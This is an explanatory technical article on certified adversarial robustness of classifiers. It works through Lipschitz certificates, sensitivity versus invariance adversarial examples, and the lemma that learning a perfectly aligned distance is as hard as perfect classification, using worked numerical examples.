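# The computational hardness of learning a distance for provable adversarial robustness

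## What does a robustness guarantee assume about distance?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier mislabel a picture with high confidence. Many defences followed, and attackers broke many of them. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference proved inadequate soon after the organisers announced them.

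That record led researchers to look for proofs. A certificate is a proof that a classifier's output stays constant for every input within a stated distance, the certified radius, of a given input. This is useful only if the inputs inside the radius share a true label, which depends on how distance is measured. The usual measures are simple formulas on pixel values, and they match human judgement poorly. This raises the questions of whether a better distance can be learned and whether learning it is any easier than learning the labels.

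### The setting

An input x is a list of n numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so n is 784. A classifier f gives every input one of a fixed set of labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a labelling oracle O, which gives the true label of every possible input. For digits, it could be a panel of people. If an input fits none of the labels, O assigns it to the garbage class, written ⊥. The training and test data cover only some of the inputs that people can label, because dataset builders centre, straighten and clean the images. An attacker can use inputs outside that part, and O labels those too.

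The attacker starts from an input x with true label y and may submit any x′ whose distance d(x, x′) is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Usually d is a norm of the difference between the two inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ0 counts the altered pixels. The robust error of f is then the expected worst case over the ball of radius ε:

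robust error = average over (x, y) of [1 if some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0]

Suppose f misclassifies 5 of 100 test images. It classifies another 8 correctly, but each of those 8 is within distance ε of an image that f misclassifies. The ordinary error is 5% and the robust error is 13%.

### How a certificate arises

Nobody can check every x′ in a ball individually, so certification needs an argument that covers them all. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides existing methods into three families: relaxation, which replaces the network with simpler functions that bound it; randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input; and Lipschitz methods, whose argument is short.

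A classifier of this kind computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Let m be the gap at x between the winning score and the runner-up. Suppose the gap between the winner and any rival changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L is a Lipschitz constant of the gap. At an input x′, the gap is still at least m − L·d(x, x′), which is positive as long as d(x, x′) is less than m/L. The winner therefore cannot change within that distance, and m/L is the certified radius. For example, if m = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.5, and at distance 0.3 the gap is at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8.

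Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a sharper form of the rule by bounding the slope of each score gap only in a neighbourhood of x. This helps because a good classifier is nearly flat inside a class and steep at the boundary, and a global constant reflects the steep part. Their local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which makes the radius proportionally larger. For linear classifiers the radius is exact. Tsuzuku and colleagues use a global constant for the whole list of scores instead of the gap, which divides the radius by an extra factor of √2. With m = 2 and a constant of 4, the radius shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.35.

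Finding L is the practical difficulty. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound it for each layer and multiply the results, which takes little compute but gives a loose bound. They estimated that the bound was about 40 times too large for a network with ordinary training, so they trained networks to keep it small relative to the gap. Newer designs fix the constant in advance. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson built networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and between one and two billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Once the constant is known, computing a certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

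The derivation of m/L assumed only that the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it holds for any distance with this property. Using a norm is a firm convention, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes a norm ball in its description of certifiable robustness. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) states the Lipschitz condition for an arbitrary metric.

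The rule works just as well for an absurd distance. Let p be the brightness, from 0 to 1, of an image's top-left pixel, and let the distance between two images be the difference in p. Take a classifier that labels an image "seven" when 4p − 2 is positive and "three" when it is negative. Its gap changes by 4 per unit of this distance. An image whose top-left pixel is white has p = 1, so m = 2 and the certified radius is again 0.5. The certificate is correct, since the classifier labels every image with p above 0.5 "seven", whatever digit it shows.

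No one would deploy that classifier, but milder cases occur with ordinary norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues show pairs of images that lie within one certified radius and look clearly different. They also note that if training requires a very large radius, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust because it gives every input the same label.

### Failures of sensitivity and failures of invariance

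A classifier f can go wrong inside the ball in two opposite ways. The familiar one is a sensitivity adversarial example. For an input x that f labels correctly, this is an x′ within ε of x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). The definition does not include the true label of x′, which researchers assume is the same as that of x because the change is small.

An invariance adversarial example is an x′ within ε of x where the true label has changed to another proper label but f(x′) = f(x). Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. An overly invariant model classifies both images as a 3.

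Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced this second type of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the size of the change. They observed that without a limit, the same misclassified input can be either type of failure, depending on the starting point. An image of a 5 that f classifies as a 3 is a sensitivity failure if the attacker started from a correctly classified 5, and an invariance failure if the attacker started from a correctly classified 3. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit because the attack is trivial without one, since any misclassified digit in the test set would count.

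Invariance examples become possible once ε reaches r(x), the distance from x to the nearest input with a different proper label. Garbage inputs, which fit no label, do not count towards r(x), so a ball with a radius smaller than r(x) can still contain them. A label-preserving ball, in which the oracle's answer never changes, may therefore need a radius smaller than r(x).

If ε is below r(x), the classifier may still fail on inputs that are farther than ε from x but keep its true label. If ε is above r(x), a classifier with no robust error at x must misclassify the nearest input of another class. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier robust to every change of that size has to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with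 a smaller ε has no guarantee against the noise. No value of ε solves both problems, because ℓ2 distance assigns the same size to both changes.

### Two definitions of robust error

The robust error defined above compares f(x′) with the label of the original input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call this the "constant in the ball" risk. They set beside it the "exact in the ball" risk, which compares f(x′) with the true label of x′ itself. For one starting input x, the conditions for an error are:

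- constant in the ball: some x′ within ε has f(x′) ≠ O(x)
- exact in the ball: some x′ within ε has f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

Suppose inputs are single numbers whose true label is "positive" above zero and "negative" otherwise. The ball of radius ε = 0.5 around x = 0.3 then reaches down to −0.2. A classifier identical to the oracle correctly labels −0.2 "negative", but the constant-in-the-ball definition counts this as an error. A flawed classifier that labels everything above −1 "positive" is constant on the whole ball and has a certified radius of 1.3 at x, so it makes no error by that definition. The exact-in-the-ball definition does count an error, because the classifier mislabels −0.2.

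Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case. The inputs are strings of bits, distance is the number of differing bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so for any budget of one bit or more, the true labelling has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the maximum, even though its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. They prefer the exact version for this reason, but evaluating it requires the oracle's answer everywhere in the ball. The constant version requires only the label of x and the classifier.

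Certificates bound the constant version of the risk, for the same practical reason. If the true label is the same throughout each ball, so that O(x′) = O(x), the two definitions coincide. Otherwise, a certificate does not bound the exact risk. Using human labellers, Tramèr and colleagues found that the two risks do differ for a certified digit classifier.

### An aligned distance

What property of a distance would remove the conflict between sensitivity and invariance? The definition from Tramèr and colleagues runs as follows. A distance d is aligned with the oracle O if, for every input x with O(x) = y, and for all inputs x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

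d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

In words, every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. The garbage class counts as another label here, unlike in r(x). The inequality is strict and covers all possible inputs, including those that would never appear in data. The distance need not be a metric. It may be asymmetric, break the triangle inequality, or be zero for two different inputs. Under an aligned distance, each labelled input has a ball around it that contains its whole class and nothing else, so a suitable budget exists at every point.

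This condition is very strong. Ordinary distance already fails it in the example with positive and negative numbers: 0.3 is 4.7 away from 5, which shares its label, but only 0.5 away from −0.2, which does not. Tramèr and colleagues call norms "clearly misaligned" with human perception of natural images. More generally, every norm is misaligned if the oracle gives some label to at least two inputs but not to all inputs. Let a and b be two inputs with that label, and let s be the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, every input is at least s/2 from a or from b. The label changes somewhere on the straight line from a to any input with a different label, so the line contains an input x with the label of a and, less than s/2 from x, an input with another label. Since a or b shares the label of x but is at least s/2 away from it, the norm is misaligned.

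So an aligned distance has to jump at the class boundary. For the positive and negative numbers, one such distance is 0 between two numbers with the same label and 1 otherwise. It is a pseudometric, since different inputs can have distance zero. This distance only restates the labelling, which gives some intuition for the hardness lemma of Tramèr and colleagues that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A certificate could rely on a weaker condition than alignment, since it requires only that each ball it covers contain inputs with a single label.

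### Separate distances for the predictor and the oracle

The earlier paper *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) gives the classifier and the oracle separate distances. It splits the predictor f₁ into a feature extractor g₁ and a simple decision rule applied to the features, and it splits the oracle f₂ in the same way, with its own extractor g₂. The distance d₁(x, x′) is the distance between the predictor's features of x and x′, and d₂(x, x′) is the distance between the oracle's. Both are pseudometrics on the inputs. If a background pixel plays no part in how people read a digit, two images that differ only in that pixel have d₂ = 0.

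An adversarial example is now a pair of inputs that have the same true label and a distance d₂ below a small threshold δ₂, but get different answers from the predictor. A predictor is "strong-robust" if, given that two inputs have the same true label and d₂ < δ₂, its answers agree with probability above 1 − η, for a small η.

When does closeness for the oracle carry over to the predictor? The condition is that for all pairs of inputs

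d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁.

Assume that the predictor is continuous almost everywhere, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that inputs with d₁ < δ₁ get the same answer except in cases of probability zero. Then the proof is a chain: close for the oracle, hence close for the predictor, hence the same answer. (They call the condition a "finer topology" for the predictor, which reverses the usual sense of the term.)

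The condition is sufficient for strong-robustness but not necessary, although they also claim that every strong-robust predictor meets it. Their proof of that claim assumes that inputs with d₁ above δ₁ must get different answers, which does not follow from continuity. Their example of a predictor that answers 1 to everything is a counterexample. It is strong-robust whatever features it extracts, including features on which inputs that are close for the oracle lie far apart.

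The sufficient condition still explains how some attacks work. If the predictor relies on a feature that the oracle ignores, an attacker can change that feature until the prediction flips, without moving the input any distance under d₂. Wang and colleagues mention spam with added words in a font too small for readers to notice, and detectors of malicious PDF files that rely on signs such as a long comment section. An earlier attack evaded two such detectors every time. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on a deep residual network for images, random changes at the lowest strength left accuracy at 94.09%, compared with 94.11% on clean images, while adversarial changes of the same strength cut it to 58.33%. They infer that the network's distance d₁ grows sharply in a few directions in which perceived distance does not.

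However, strong-robustness considers only pairs with the same true label, so invariance failures never count against a predictor, and the constant classifier satisfies the definition. The framework also takes the oracle's distance d₂ as given. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that d₂ is difficult to write down for most tasks, and they raise the objection that if one could easily model the oracle, there would be little need for a learned classifier. They answer that an oracle can exist and still be too slow to use. For example, a sandbox can determine whether a PDF is malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and monitoring what it does, but it cannot do so for every file at the speed a detector needs. This answer works when the oracle is a machine, but the objection still holds when the oracle is human perception. The hardness lemma is in effect a formal version of that objection.

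### What "as hard as" means

Statements about hardness rely on the idea of polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far more than any computer can carry out. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough border between feasible and infeasible computation.

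PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard model of learning from examples. The learner receives random labeled inputs and must, with a chosen high probability, return a classifier whose error on new inputs from the same source is at most a chosen value. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in n and in the precision and confidence required. The classifier may therefore be wrong on rare inputs, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

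A reduction solves one problem by using a solver for another. If a solver for problem B, plus a little extra work, also solves problem A, then B is at least as hard as A. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) gives a reduction that learns robust classifiers by calling an ordinary PAC learner many times. The number of calls depends on the logarithm of the size of the perturbation set, which contains the altered versions of an input that an attacker may submit. The paper proves that no reduction can avoid such a dependence in general. Gourdeau and colleagues use a reduction in the opposite direction to show that robust learning inherits the hardness of ordinary learning. The lemma on aligned distances also uses reductions, one from the distance to the classifier and one back, but it concerns perfect agreement with the oracle on every input and sets no limit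 on running time or the number of examples.

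## Is a perfectly aligned distance as hard to build as the oracle?

Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues states that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, a function f with f(x) = O(x) for every x. Under an aligned distance, each input is closer to every member of its class than to any input outside it. The proof shows how to turn such a distance into a perfect classifier and vice versa.

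### From a distance to a classifier

Suppose we have a program that computes an aligned distance d between any two inputs. For each of the C labels c, we store any one input a(c) with that label as an exemplar. To classify a new input x, we compute its distance to each exemplar and return the label of the nearest one.

To see why the answer is always correct, let y be the true label of x. The exemplar a(y) shares this label, and every other exemplar has a different one. Alignment then gives

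d(x, a(y)) < d(x, a(c)) for every label c other than y.

So a(y) is the unique nearest exemplar to x, and the rule returns y. This holds for every x, including inputs that an attacker has altered, because alignment covers all possible inputs. The argument doesn't require symmetry or the triangle inequality. Any member of a class can serve as its exemplar, so a sloppy 7 works as well as a tidy one.

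Classifying an input takes C evaluations of the distance, one per class. For MNIST, this is ten evaluations per image, and the ten stored images total 7,840 pixel values. The classifier needs no training beyond what produced the distance. If a learning procedure builds an aligned distance from m labelled examples, at most C more examples are enough to turn that distance into a perfect classifier.

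A single exemplar per class is enough only because the alignment is perfect. Balcan, Blum and Srebro (2008), in *A Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions*, study similarity scores between −1 and 1 under which all but a small fraction of inputs are more similar on average to inputs with the same label than to inputs with the other label, by at least γ. Their classifier compares a new input with a stored sample of each class and picks the class with the higher average similarity. They prove that with (16/γ²) ln(2/δ) examples per class, the error exceeds that fraction by at most δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. For γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this is about 2,120 examples per class.

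### From a classifier to a distance

A perfect classifier f can be used to build an aligned distance. Let the distance between x and x′ be 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because inputs with the same label as x are at distance 0 from x, while all others are at distance 1. Computing it takes two classifications and one comparison of labels.

Some practical methods for learning distances have much the same goal. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes maximally collapsing metric learning, which is designed to move all examples of a class to a single point, far from the points of the other classes. But this method learns only linear transformations of the inputs, which often cannot collapse the classes completely.

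### A worked example

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 6, each labeled "odd" or "even". The table gives the distance from 3 to each number under the ordinary distance and under two distances built from the labels.

| Distance from 3 to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 for the same label, 1 otherwise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
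| 0 if identical, 1 for the same label, 2 otherwise | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With 1 and 2 as exemplars, ordinary distance makes the nearest-exemplar rule label 3 and 5 "even", because both are closer to 2 than to 1. No other choice of exemplars gets more than four of the six numbers right. The 0/1 distance puts 3 at distance 0 from 1 and distance 1 from 2, so the rule correctly labels 3 "odd", and it labels the other five numbers correctly too.

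The 0/1 distance is only a pseudometric, but the distance in the last row of the table is a true metric. It is symmetric and zero only for identical inputs, and it obeys the triangle inequality because no distance exceeds 2 and any two nonzero distances add up to at least 2. It is also aligned, since inputs with the same label are at most 1 apart and inputs with different labels are 2 apart. The same construction works for any perfect classifier on any set of inputs and needs only one extra check, whether the two inputs are identical. Requiring a metric therefore makes the task no harder. This does not conflict with the earlier result that norms are misaligned, because a norm must double when the difference between two inputs doubles, and this metric does not.

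The classifier does have to be perfect. Suppose f makes one mistake and labels 3 "even". Under the 0/1 distance, 1 and 5 are then as far from 3 as they are from the even numbers, and 3 is closer to the even numbers than to 1 and 5. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 are at distance 0 from 3, just as they are from one another, so alignment fails at all six inputs.

The classifier also depends on the exemplars, because one distance can be aligned with several oracles. The metric in the last row is also aligned with an oracle that gives each of the six numbers its own label, since every number is closer to itself than to any other. With this metric, two exemplars labelled "odd" and "even" give the parity classifier, and six exemplars with six different labels give a classifier that identifies each number.

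### Inputs that fit no label

The oracle O can also return the garbage class ⊥. Tramèr and colleagues define f with only C possible outputs and store only C exemplars, so their f cannot match O on garbage inputs. Adding an exemplar for the garbage class and a corresponding output to f fixes this. Each classification then takes C + 1 distance evaluations, or eleven for MNIST.

Adding 2.5 and 4.5 to the six whole numbers shows the effect. Both are garbage because neither is odd or even. Under the metric with values 0, 1 and 2, the input 2.5 is at distance 2 from both exemplars, 1 and 2, so the rule can only break the tie arbitrarily. If 4.5 is a third exemplar, it is at distance 1 from 2.5, so the rule correctly returns ⊥.

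The recipe for building a distance also requires the extra output. If f can only output "odd" or "even" and labels 2.5 "odd", the 0/1 distance from 1 to 2.5 is 0, the same as from 1 to 3. This violates alignment, which requires 1 to be strictly closer to 3 than to 2.5.

Matching the oracle everywhere also makes alignment more demanding, because the condition must hold even when x is garbage. For a digit oracle, a photograph of a cat and a screen of static must be closer to each other than either is to any digit. If alignment holds only for inputs with a proper label, the nearest-exemplar rule gives meaningless answers on garbage inputs, though it still classifies all properly labeled inputs correctly.

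### A gap in the published proof

Before the nearest-exemplar step, Tramèr and colleagues make an argument about limits. They take a sequence of inputs that share the label of x and lie farther and farther from it, and call the limit of these distances the distance to the furthest such input. They then take a sequence of inputs with other labels that lie closer and closer to x, and consider the limit of those distances. They claim that alignment makes the second limit strictly larger than the first. This does not follow, because the distances in the second sequence can be strictly larger at every step and still converge to the same value as those in the first.

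An example shows that this can happen even with a true metric. Return to the numbers labelled "positive" above zero and "negative" otherwise. For two different inputs x and x′, let m = 1 + |x| + |x′|. Set their distance to 3 − 1/m if they share a label and to 3 + 1/m if they do not, and let identical inputs have distance 0. Inputs with the same label are then always less than 3 apart and inputs with different labels always more than 3 apart, so the distance is aligned. It is also a metric, since all nonzero distances lie between 2 and 4 and any two of them add up to at least 4. From x = 1, the distances are:

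- to 8, 98 and 998: 2.9, 2.99 and 2.999
- to −8, −98 and −998: 3.1, 3.01 and 3.001

Both limits are 3.

The lemma still holds because the nearest-exemplar rule compares x with a finite number of exemplars, and the definition of alignment settles each comparison without taking a limit. With 98 and −98 as exemplars, x = 1 is 2.99 from one and 3.01 from the other, so the rule returns "positive". But the error removes the guaranteed margin between the classes, so the distances can be so close that rounding changes the answer.

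For digital images the strict gap exists because there are only finitely many of them. Some image of the same class is therefore the furthest from x, some image of another class is the nearest, and under alignment the first is strictly closer to x than the second.

### What the equivalence establishes

The lemma rules out a perfectly aligned distance being easy to build while a perfect classifier is hard, or the reverse. Both tasks can still be easy. Multiplying two numbers is as hard as squaring one in the same sense, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and neither is difficult. In the example with odd and even numbers, checking the last digit solves both tasks. The lemma does not prove that any particular oracle is hard to learn, whether in running time or in the number of examples.

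Such a proof for one task would also apply to the other, however, because the two recipes add little work. If an aligned distance takes one millisecond to evaluate and there are ten labels, the classifier built from it takes about ten milliseconds. So if the number of labels is moderate and no fast program can compute a given oracle, no fast program can compute an aligned distance for it either.

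Not every reduction has this property. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compares ordinary robust classifiers with detectors, which are classifiers that may also reject an input. Suppose a detector labels the original input x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels any altered input within distance ε of x. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2. Given an altered input x′, the classifier runs the detector and returns its label if the detector accepts x′. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. Such an input always exists, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. By the triangle inequality, any input the search finds is within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly.

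This construction needs no additional training data, but it halves the radius and requires a search that is intractable for neural networks. Because of this search, Tramèr notes, proofs that robust classification is computationally hard do not carry over to detection. The classifier in Lemma 4 is exact and needs only C distance evaluations, so computational hardness does carry over to the distance.

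A reduction can be useful even when nobody has proved that either task is hard. Tramèr used his reduction to check 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9 implied a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, for which the best known figure was 30%. It was more likely that the tests had used weak attacks, and later attacks did break several of the detectors.

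Lemma 4 allows a similar check on any distance that someone claims is perfectly aligned, and this check takes less computation because the resulting classifier is practical to run. The classifier stores one exemplar per class and assigns each image in a labelled test set to the class of the nearest exemplar. Any mistake disproves alignment, because the misclassified image is at least as close to an exemplar of the wrong class as to the exemplar of its own. A perfect score is weaker evidence, since a test set contains only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

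### Is such a distance out of reach?

Tramèr and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the lemma, that "in general we cannot hope to have such a distance function". This conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can hope for a perfect classifier, which the proof does not supply.

For photographs, the premise had good empirical support. Tramèr put the best robust accuracy achieved without extra training data at about 79% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. If such small changes preserve the true labels, a perfectly aligned distance would give a classifier that makes no errors on the altered images. Finding that distance would therefore also be a breakthrough in classification.

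The conclusion goes too far as a claim about what is possible. An aligned distance exists for every oracle, because the 0/1 recipe works with O itself in place of f. If O is a panel of people, one can evaluate this distance by showing the panel two images and comparing the answers, and if O is the sandbox that checks PDF files, by running it on two files and comparing the results. Tramèr writes that researchers usually take human perception as proof that a robust classifier exists, and he infers that some efficient natural process must achieve robustness on natural images. To the extent that this process reproduces the oracle's labels, it also provides an aligned distance. Researchers lack a program that does the same and a way to learn one from data.

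The conclusion is correct in one sense of "in general", where the oracle may be any labelling, but this rests on a separate argument. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 1 to 5. The label of 6 could still be either of the two, and the data give no reason to prefer one. Learning a distance does not help, because the distance and the stored exemplars together give 6 a single label, so the distance is aligned with at most one of the two possible oracles.

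There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, and no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Learning either a distance or a classifier perfectly therefore requires assumptions that restrict the oracle.

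## What if the distance need only be roughly or locally right?

Under perfect alignment, any member of a class can serve as its exemplar. Ackerman and Dasgupta (2014) study the same condition in *Incremental Clustering*, where the task is to divide data into groups without labels, and observe that no weaker condition allows exemplars to be chosen this freely. If the condition fails, some input x is at least as close to some z from another class as to some a from its own. With a and z as the exemplars, the nearest-exemplar rule then mislabels x or faces a tie.

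A user can relax the requirements on the distance by storing many exemplars instead of one per class, tolerating errors on some inputs, or trusting the distance only at short range. These changes weaken the link between the distance and the classifier to different degrees.

### Continuous distances always fail somewhere

Researchers usually compute distances with continuous functions, meaning that small enough changes in the inputs change the distance as little as one likes. All norms are continuous. So is the distance between two embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs, if the network's operations are continuous. The perceptual distance LPIPS is an example. But the aligned distances built from labels jump at the class boundary, and a short argument, not taken from a published source, shows that they must.

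Assume that the input space is connected, which means roughly that it consists of one piece, as the space of all lists of n real numbers does. Assume also that the oracle uses a finite number of labels, and at least two. Then some input b lies right at the edge of a class to which it does not belong. In other words, there is a sequence of inputs z₁, z₂, … that all share one label, different from the label of b, and that come arbitrarily close to b. (If no class had such an input at its edge, the classes would be separate pieces of the space.) Now suppose that a distance d is both continuous and aligned:

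- Alignment at zₙ gives d(zₙ, z₁) < d(zₙ, b), because z₁ has the label of zₙ and b does not.
- As zₙ approaches b, continuity turns this into d(b, z₁) ≤ d(b, b).
- Alignment at b gives d(b, b) < d(b, z₁), because b has its own label and z₁ does not.

The last two lines contradict each other. For a metric or pseudometric, d(b, b) = 0, so the distance from z₁ to b would have to be both zero and positive. The argument does not depend on symmetry or the triangle inequality, so it applies to any continuous score for pairs of inputs.

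A similar difficulty remains for digital images, even though they form a finite set, on which every function is continuous. Suppose we turn a 3 into a 5 by changing one pixel at a time by one grey level. At some point, a single step leads from an image z that is still a 3 to an image b that is not. Alignment requires b to be farther from z than every other 3 is, whatever the handwriting, even though nobody could see the difference between z and b. A distance that changes gradually can meet this requirement only if it makes the distance between any two 3s almost zero.

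Continuity rules out a perfectly aligned distance, but the failure can be confined to a thin region, which still allows a nearly perfect classifier. In the earlier example of positive and negative numbers, let g(x) be 100x, cut off at 1 and −1, and let the distance between x and x′ be |g(x) − g(x′)|. All numbers from 0.01 upwards are then at distance 0 from one another and at distance 2 from all numbers from −0.01 downwards, so alignment can fail only if at least one of the inputs lies between −0.01 and 0.01. With 5 and −5 as exemplars, the nearest-exemplar rule classifies every number correctly except 0, which is equally far from both.

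Garbage inputs can also make a continuous distance possible. Suppose that "positive" starts at 1 and "negative" ends at −1, that everything strictly between them is garbage, and that alignment need hold only at inputs with a proper label. Let g(x) now be x, cut off at 1 and −1. Every input labeled "positive" is then at distance 0 from the others with that label, more than 0 from any garbage input and 2 from any input labeled "negative". The same holds with the two labels swapped. This continuous pseudometric passes the weaker test but fails the full one, because the garbage input 0.9 is closer to 1 than to the garbage input −0.9. The weaker test is reasonable for digits, since an image halfway between two digits is often illegible.

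### Distances that are right on average

Suppose two classes are equally common, and a triple consists of a random query, a random exemplar from its own class and a random exemplar from the other. The triple is misordered if the query is at least as close to the exemplar from the other class. If ties count as errors, the nearest-exemplar rule with one random exemplar per class errs on exactly the misordered triples, so its expected error equals the fraction δ of triples that are misordered. With C classes and a misordering rate of at most δ against each rival class, the expected error is at most (C − 1)δ. For the ten digits, a rate of 1% could therefore mean an error of up to 9%.

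Ordinary distance does fairly well by this measure even where it is far from aligned. Suppose the numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the usual labels. The query 0.1 is 0.8 away from the exemplar 0.9 but only 0.3 away from the exemplar −0.2, so this triple is misordered. One in twelve triples is misordered, so the expected error is about 8.3%.

Storing more exemplars helps. Draw k independent pairs, each with one exemplar from either class, and let each pair vote for the class of its nearer member. If a pair orders a given query correctly with probability 1/2 + γ, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, limits the probability that the majority is wrong to

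exp(−2kγ²).

For γ = 0.1 and an error of 1%, about 230 pairs are enough. Each classification then takes about 460 distance evaluations instead of two.

In the example with evenly spread numbers, a random pair misorders a positive query x with probability (1 − 2x)²/2 if x is below 0.5, and never if x is larger. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the query:

| Query x | Probability that one pair misorders it | Pairs that suffice for 1% error |
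|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 72 |
| 0.01 | 48% | about 5,900 |

An attacker can move an input from 0.3 to 0.01 without changing its true label, and this raises the error of a single random pair from 8% to 48%. A low average error over the data does not protect against this.

Several papers study methods closely related to the voting rule. In *On Learning with Dissimilarity Functions*, Wang, Yang and Feng build classifiers from many simple rules that each depend on one pair of examples. Their results stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the distances, such as squaring them all. Kar and Jain (2011), in *Similarity-based Learning via Data Driven Embeddings*, generalize this approach so that the size of the difference between two similarities can also count and some pairs can carry more weight than others. They bound the probability that the vote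 fails at a given input by 2 exp(−γ²k/8). For γ = 0.1 and an error of 1%, this requires about 4,240 pairs instead of 230, in part because the bound also guarantees that the vote wins by a margin. *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (2018) combines rules of the same form when the learner has no numerical distances, only some answers to questions like "is x closer to a or to b?".

Voting cannot correct an order that is wrong more often than right at a particular query. Suppose every pair orders the same 60% of queries correctly and the other 40% wrongly. The order is right with an average probability of 0.6, but the vote errs on 40% of the queries, however many pairs take part. Balcan and colleagues give a similar example in their theory of similarity functions. Three quarters of the positive inputs lie at (1, 1) and the rest at (−1, 1), while three quarters of the negative inputs lie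 at (−1, −1) and the rest at (1, −1). The similarity of two inputs is the product of their first coordinates. Its average is 0.25 for two inputs with the same label and −0.25 for two with different labels, a gap of 0.5. But the similarity ignores the second coordinate, which alone determines the label, so no classifier based on the similarity can exceed 75% accuracy. In general, a gap of γ between these averages guarantees only an error of at most 1/2 − 3γ/128, which is 48.8% in this example.

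Suppose that the order is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ at every input in the two classes, including any that an attacker could choose. The distance is then fully equivalent to the oracle again, though the argument for this also has no published source. The probability that a vote among k pairs goes wrong on at least one of the roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size is at most 10¹⁸⁸⁸ · exp(−2kγ²). For γ = 0.1, this falls below 1% at about 218,000 pairs, so a single stored set of that size almost certainly labels every such image correctly. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to n/γ², which is polynomial in the input size. Lemma 4 therefore depends little on the order being perfect, since a distance that is right slightly more often than chance at every input is enough to produce a perfect classifier.

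### When some exemplars mislead

Under average alignment, some exemplars can make classification worse. *On a Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions* (Balcan and Blum, 2006) gives an example in which the inputs are arrows of length 1 and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Half of the positive arrows point at 30° and half at 150°, and all the negative arrows point at −30°. An arrow at 30° has a similarity of 0.5 with the negative arrows, but only 0.25 on average with the positive ones. A rule that compares average similarities therefore mislabels half of the positive class. If the rule ignores the exemplars at 150° and counts each negative exemplar at half weight, every arrow's weighted average similarity is 0.25 higher with its own class than with the other.

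Balcan and Blum require that suitable weights exist, but the designer of the similarity function need not know them. The learner stores a random sample of each class, describes every input by its similarities to the stored examples, and uses further labelled inputs to learn how much each similarity should count. The number of stored examples needed depends on the gap γ and the permitted error, but not on the number of pixels. However, finding the weights that make the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known and most theorists doubt that one exists. Practical algorithms minimise a smoother penalty instead. Standard similarity functions may satisfy Balcan and Blum's condition poorly, so *Similarity Learning for Provably Accurate Sparse Linear Classification* (2012) trains the similarity function itself, using a version of the condition with such a penalty as the objective.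 A weaker distance thus shifts part of the learning from the distance to the choice and weighting of stored examples.

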